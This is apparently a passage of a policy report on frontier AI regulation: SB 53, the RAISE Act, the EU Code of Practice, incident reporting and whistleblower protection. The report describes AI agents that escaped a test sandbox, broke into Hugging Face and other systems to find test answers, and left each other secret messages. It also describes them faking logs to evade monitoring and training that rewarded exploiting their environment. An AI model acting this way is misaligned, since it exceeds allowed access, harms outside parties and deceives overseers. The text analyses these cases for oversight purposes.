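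The old policy may still have had some effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and claims that the old policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. Only Anthropic can say whether it would have built those safeguards without the policy. The episode suggests that a company will keep a voluntary promise only as long as it is willing to bear the burden alone, and the promise to pause was designed for a situation in which that burden would be far heavier.

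### Do promises prepare the ground for law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments often argue that they let companies work out good practices, which legislators can then make compulsory. The history partly supports this argument. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which clearly overlap with those frameworks. Companies were publishing frameworks and model reports before any of these laws required them to. This would help a legislator, since a company can hardly call a duty impossible when its competitor already performs it.

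State legislators copied the format of the companies' frameworks more than their strictest contents. SB 53 makes a framework binding but lets the developer set the thresholds. None of the three state laws turned the Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks into a general duty. The legislators also kept some of the frameworks' vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53.

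Companies can also respond to such a law by keeping their voluntary commitments separate from their legal obligations. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The legal duty to comply probably applies only to the compliance framework. If so, the law did not cover the more comprehensive policy, and Anthropic was free to rewrite it two months later.

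Regulation has also influenced voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The first four did so while weakening their most demanding promise, which was to pause.

Under a rival theory, promises delay law by making it look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The evidence is mixed. California and the EU passed laws after companies had made promises, but the US Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, although the same companies have been making promises since 2023, and the United Kingdom still relies on voluntary testing. Commitments probably make a law easier to write once legislators want one, but there is no evidence in these cases that they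 lead legislators to want one.

### The call for a pacing pact

On 4 September 2026, the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies for another voluntary agreement. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the companies would jointly negotiate this "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, and third parties would verify it. The legislators were responding to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. They said the pact should not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

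The proposal addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Under a joint agreement, unlike a unilateral promise, a company that slows down does not fall behind the other signatories, and outside verification would give each company some assurance that its competitors were not cheating.

Agreeing on terms would be much harder. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable rules. None offered to stop first, and none had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A pact among American companies alone would not meet their condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered to host outside evaluators, who could do some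 of the verification if the companies reached an agreement.

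## Legal duties to publish safety frameworks and model reports

By the time the three legislators called for a pacing pact, California law already required companies to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, as the industry had earlier promised to do. The EU had similar requirements. Companies still write most of the content themselves, so the effect of these laws depends heavily on whether anyone can hold them to what they write.

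### What California and New York require

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. But the statute text at AGORA requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could seemingly comply by saying so.

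The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If a developer drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 March and releases a model without it on 2 March, the public may not see the new framework until 31 March. The model report is due by 2 March and must summarise the steps the company took under its framework, so an attentive reader might notice that something was missing, but would still be comparing the report with an out-of-date framework.

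The basic model report contains mostly product information: the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report, so a company that already published thorough system cards has little to add.

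Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies almost all of California's publication requirements. Unlike California's law, it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which could give the state a stronger case against a vague framework. New York's Department of Financial Services can also consider further publication requirements through regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law.

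### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more detailed than either state law. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Marram, the hypothetical developer that set its threshold above anything it expected to build for years, would have to justify that threshold and forecast when its models would reach it.

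The chapter also requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company makes this judgement itself, but its model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer valid. The report must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, so an official can see some of what the model did as well as its score.

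Most of this material goes to the AI Office. The company need only publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The public therefore has a weaker right to information in the EU than in California, although EU officials have a right to much more than Californian officials do.

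| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt it |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days, if material | Published with reasons within 30 days, if material | To the AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
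| Model report due | By deployment | By deployment | By the time the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Who sees the documents | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |

In its annual review under the Code, the company must record each time it did not follow its framework and why, and plan how to prevent future breaches if they seem likely. Neither state law requires this record or plan.

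### Who signed the Code and what they gain

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An April copy of the list had 28. Eight names had since disappeared and one had been added, but none of the eight was a well-known frontier model developer. Most signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not currently apply to them.

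xAI signed only the safety chapter, as it had announced in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. No Chinese developer is on the list.

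The Code creates no duties of its own. Meta, which did not sign it, has the same obligations under the AI Act as Google, which did. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they keep those obligations. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), these other companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported a general expectation that signatories would also face smaller fines.

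The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. According to the European Commission, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of these duties need four claims to be true:

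1. What companies publish is accurate.
2. Outsiders can check it.
3. Someone can penalise a company that misleads the public or breaks its own rules.
4. Companies therefore act more safely.

Under both state laws, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The main objection is that a statement can be accurate and still reveal little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law on ten principles and found partial alignment at best, even on transparency. Some of the low ratings are for things outside the law's purpose, such as controlling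 the quality of training data, but the criticism fits the frameworks well because a company can truthfully describe a weak plan.

Outsiders can check some claims by comparing a company's documents with each other and with its conduct. Google's 12 February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer before it answers, illustrates how much this can reveal. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes what followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies follow their safety policies.

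When the group asked Google whether it had published new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public had used that model for seven days before Google published its report.

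That inference may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason. Google's promise seems to apply in either case, since it depends on performance rather than on which model produced it. SB 53 is less clear, because it requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer describes in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

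Nobody outside Google could settle the matter from public documents. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company ran its tests well. The AI Office is better placed to judge because it can read the full reports and ask for more examples of what a model did, but it needs staff to do so. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

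### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the launch as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

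The framework also contains safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that the High label required these safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with*, reported the company's reply. The two sides read the rule differently:

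- Midas Project: High cyber capability → misalignment safeguards.
- OpenAI: High cyber capability *and* long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards.

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently over extended periods. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied depended on this ability. OpenAI said that it had found no such ability in the model, based on its tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

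OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the rule in the system card. It published the card with the model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that two other outside critics agreed with him. She also notes that the card's introduction refers to "activating associated safeguards", while on page 29 OpenAI concedes that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

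SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance but not compliance itself. If OpenAI believed its own reading of its framework, the exception could protect it from a charge of misleading the public, but a court might still find that it hadn't followed the framework. The statute doesn't specify whose reading of an unclear framework should prevail. OpenAI would presumably argue that courts should give substantial weight to a company's reasonable reading of its own document. If a court accepted that, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks.

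The dispute could also discourage caution. OpenAI gave the model the High label before it was sure the label was correct, which exposed the company to a claim that it had broken the law. Another developer with an uncertain result might wait for proof before applying the label.

No official finding appears to have followed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for internal use. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) described the February episode as a claim that safety experts had made and OpenAI had disputed.

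Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties when a developer breaches SB 53's duties to publish a framework and follow it, and only large developers face those penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish model reports in California and New York, but neither law provides a civil penalty if they don't. The Midas Project could read the documents, find an apparent breach and tell the press, but it could not make the state investigate or find out whether the state had done so.

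### Whether companies act differently

Before SB 53 took effect, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). If she was right, the law would mainly stop them from backsliding.

The Future of Life Institute found that five American developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This is the best sign that developers changed their documents, but it concerns what they wrote rather than how they tested their models.

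By contrast, the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, four months after the EU's duties began and just before California's did. The index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing, risks and use. The fall is weak evidence about the laws' effects, because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies that disclose little, including xAI. The index also measures public information, whereas the EU requires developers to give most of the material to officials. It is more useful as a baseline for California, provided that the researchers use the same questions and companies in later editions.

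Anthropic's decision to write a separate compliance framework is the clearest example of a company adapting to SB 53. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. It defines tiers of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each tier. SB 53 allows this because it requires a framework to cover the listed topics, but does not require a company to submit its strictest policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because it is easy to follow.

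A company can satisfy the law with one document, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. But a careful lawyer would recommend a separate, modest legal document, because once a company can be penalized for breaking its framework, every firm promise in it becomes a liability. SB 53 has no minimum standard to stop the company from taking promises out, so the duty to comply with a framework gives the company a reason to write a weaker one.

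xAI's record illustrates what happens when a company keeps a firm threshold. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Had it been, xAI would have had to defend that exception as part of the framework it published, and a precise number would have made the defence harder than OpenAI's. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That could mean that xAI had made its models more honest or that it had worked to pass this particular test.

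Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes defending SB 53's approach, considers the lack of prescribed standards a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't think the companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. No such body exists for frontier AI. The EU Code comes closest, since independent experts wrote it and signatories have to keep up with the state of the art, but each company still chooses its own risk tiers.

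In these cases, outsiders caught apparent breaches that would have been harder to see without published frameworks, which gives some support to the second claim in the argument for disclosure. The evidence for the fourth claim is still very thin, as none of the cases shows a company testing for longer, delaying a release or adding a safeguard because it had to publish a document.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

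Companies can also object to disclosure itself. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California's Attorney General in federal court over another state law, which requires companies to disclose information about the data they use to train generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public and that the law is unconstitutional, and asked the court to block enforcement.

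An American company can object to a duty to publish in two ways. It can argue that a trade secret is property, so a state that forces the company to publish one takes property without paying for it. It can also argue that a state may not force a company to speak. Courts have generally been more willing to let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than to express contested opinions.

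SB 53 is less vulnerable to the property argument than the training-data law because it lets companies redact trade secrets. The speech argument may be more serious, because a framework, unlike a release date, contains the company's judgement about which risks could be catastrophic and what would be enough to prevent them. California could answer that the company chooses the content and only has to be honest about it. But the freedom to choose the content also lets a company write a weak framework, and a stricter law that prescribed the content might be harder to defend as a disclosure law.

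State laws face a further constitutional risk because American courts limit how far a state can regulate business beyond its borders. The Future of Privacy Forum considers New York's law more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge on these grounds because New York's law has a territorial limit.

When companies have the right to redact, they decide first what counts as a trade secret. Readers can see that something is missing and a general reason why, but they can't judge whether the reason is good. The EU avoids much of this problem by giving officials the full text and the public a summary. This makes trade secrets less of an obstacle to official oversight, but outsiders such as the Midas Project have much less to check.

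## Reports to governments and protection for whistleblowers

Besides publication, California and the EU require developers to report serious incidents directly to officials, and New York will do so from January 2027. California also protects some employees who warn of a danger inside their company. The reporting duties had their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident to them.

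### What developers must report, and how quickly

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
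- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

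New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the final version of the act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines and calls for far more detail than California does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists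 the contents of a report, including a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
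| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

As of May 2026, only the EU and California required AI-specific incident reporting, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that no US federal rule requires companies to report incidents or disclose their internal models.

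### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to report when nothing has gone wrong. They must send the Office of Emergency Services their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they set and tell the office about in writing.

An earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of these public assessments among the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. The summaries are now exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. One provision of SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.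 *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds such restrictions in state laws confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about threats to national security.

They also warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no legal minimum standard, a company has a reason to do less assessment. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring a large developer's binding framework to cover internal use, but the developer still decides how thoroughly to assess the risks.

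### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe break-ins at several other accounts and services, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

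Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that the company had not known about the escape during the attack, and that it made the connection only after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does little to ensure a prompt report if the developer discovers the incident late.

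The first three kinds of incident in SB 53 are fairly easy to rule out.

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights that results in death or injury | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The conduct fits, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
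| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but injured nobody |
| Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Deception is the only part of the definition that the incident could plausibly meet. Arnold and Llerena went through the definition in July and thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, published its findings in late August. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. The fake logs were almost certainly a deceptive way to avoid monitoring.

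SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of test, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The behavior in question is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment. The exception better fits a test of Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, in which a researcher told the model to try to break out.

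The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is close enough to the disasters the statute describes. One could reply that the statute's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that hundreds of agents had done both while concealing it. The condition concerns increased risk, so no disaster has to occur. On the evidence that came out in August, the argument that OpenAI had to report looks at least as good as the argument that it didn't.

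On 10 August, about two weeks before METR published that evidence, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the faked logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

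Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition to cover certain kinds of incident only if they result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the intrusion would have been covered by his stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Had the New York and Illinois laws been in force, they would have raised the same doubts, because both share California's definition.

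The EU's rules fit the intrusion better, although it is also uncertain whether they apply. Nobody died, and a break-in at Hugging Face is probably not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agents took personal data, that might count as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, but in July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, applies more clearly because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could still object that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model that is not on the EU market. One of the two models behind the agents was unreleased, but the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the objection would be weak if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU.

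If all these rules had applied and OpenAI had discovered its part in the attack on 21 July, it would have had until 24 July to report under New York's law, 26 July under the EU Code and 5 August under California's law. Its public statement on 21 July met all three deadlines. But the victim had already gone public by then, and OpenAI chose what to disclose. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders still had after the statement, such as how OpenAI had secured the sandbox, how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. California's short form would not have required answers to most of them.

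In August, OpenAI's technical report dated the behaviour that led to the breach to more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their proper tools failed, and that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded them for it. None of this had injured anyone, so it would have been hard to fit into the harm-based categories. The most likely way for California to learn of it before July was through the confidential summaries of internal risk, if OpenAI had assessed it as part of a catastrophic risk. Because the summaries are secret, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did.

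### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Pho reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

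Schwab and colleagues cite the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

The public knows about all of these incidents because a company or government institute chose to publish them, or because a journalist found out. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or it may have kept quiet. KQED made this point in July about Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI, the Chinese developers and Meta, which disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

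### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

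The word "could" would bring in near misses as well as successful attacks. But the proposal is limited to break-ins at other organisations, so an agent that defeated OpenAI's own controls without threatening anyone else might not count. It also covers monitoring without specifying what a developer would have to tell the state after finding something, which was the gap that the July intrusion had exposed.

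The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 53 only after the governor signed it. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's proposal, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

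California's legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. They probably did not, since in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper on how to implement SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do.

### Near misses and related incidents

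Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for the kinds of incident that reporting rules tend to miss. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The criteria flagged five for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use ricin. Because the researchers tested their own criteria, the results are better evidence of which incidents are hard to classify than of how well any law works. They based their criticisms of SB 53 and the AI Act on the text of the laws.

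Their main criticism is that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. SB 53's deception clause is the only trigger they found in either law that clearly applies before anyone is hurt. The reporting duty for stolen model weights is even narrower than they suggest. They quote a definition from SB 53's whistleblower chapter that includes thefts leading to property damage, but the definition that governs reporting requires death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury.

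They also point out that SB 53 assesses each incident separately. EU rules require banks and other financial companies to group IT incidents that share a root cause, and to report the group if it is serious enough. The breakouts of 2026 show why grouping might be useful for AI. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, and at least the first two companies had relied on test environments that turned out not to be isolated. An official would need reports from all three companies to see that pattern, because grouping incidents within one company would not reveal it.

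A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small state office. The UK institute recorded 19 cases in ten runs, and a developer may run thousands of tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and rapid reports for the worst. They would also extend reporting to events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. Regulators would need the power to adjust that list as they learn which events matter.

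A reporting system can miss most of the events it is meant to record, as happened in US hospitals. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department took cases of harm that reviewers had found in patients' medical records and checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems had captured them. The systems had captured about 14%. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought of the event as something they should report.

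The 14% figure doesn't apply to AI. Hospitals treat millions of patients, and the reviewers could compare the reports with an independent count from hospital records. There are only a few frontier developers, and they own the logs of what their models did. In July, some of those logs were fake. The study also didn't measure whether better reporting makes patients safer. But the cause of the underreporting probably does apply to AI. Nurses and doctors failed to report harm because they were unsure what counted, and under SB 53 an engineer has to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

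### Who can speak up

If a company decides that an incident isn't reportable, the state may hear about it only from an employee. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. It also forbids developers to use contracts to prevent such reports.

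Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a strong protection because companies can usually find some other reason to fire a person.

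However, it covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Marram, the hypothetical developer, that would include the four people who test for biological weapons, but probably not a salesperson who learns that the company is going to skip the tests. Legislators also removed contractors from its coverage, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less help when something is dangerous but legal.

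SB 53 also limits whom an employee can tell. The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although anyone can use the office's portal to report a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, so employees rely on the state's general labour law. That law also covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports to a supervisor or public body about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, so for many people at a frontier developer this older law offers broader protection than one limited to catastrophic risks.

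In the EU, a general directive from 2019 protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and sometimes people who go to the press, for example if officials have failed to act. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office has its own channel, where people with inside knowledge of a provider can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but if her employer then fired her, she would probably find it hard to enforce European rights against an American company.

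California has not yet published figures on how often employees use its whistleblower protections. The Hugging Face case suggests that at least some insiders preferred to talk to reporters, which SB 53 does not protect. The attorneys general based parts of their letter on press reports, one of which cited four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. Those people may also have gone to the authorities, but the states learned about the problems from the press. The letter demanded that OpenAI protect staff who engage in protected whistleblowing or report unlawful or harmful activities.

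### What will become public

Both of California's incident channels are confidential, and the public can't request incident reports or summaries of internal risk under the public records law. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal that accepts both types of document.

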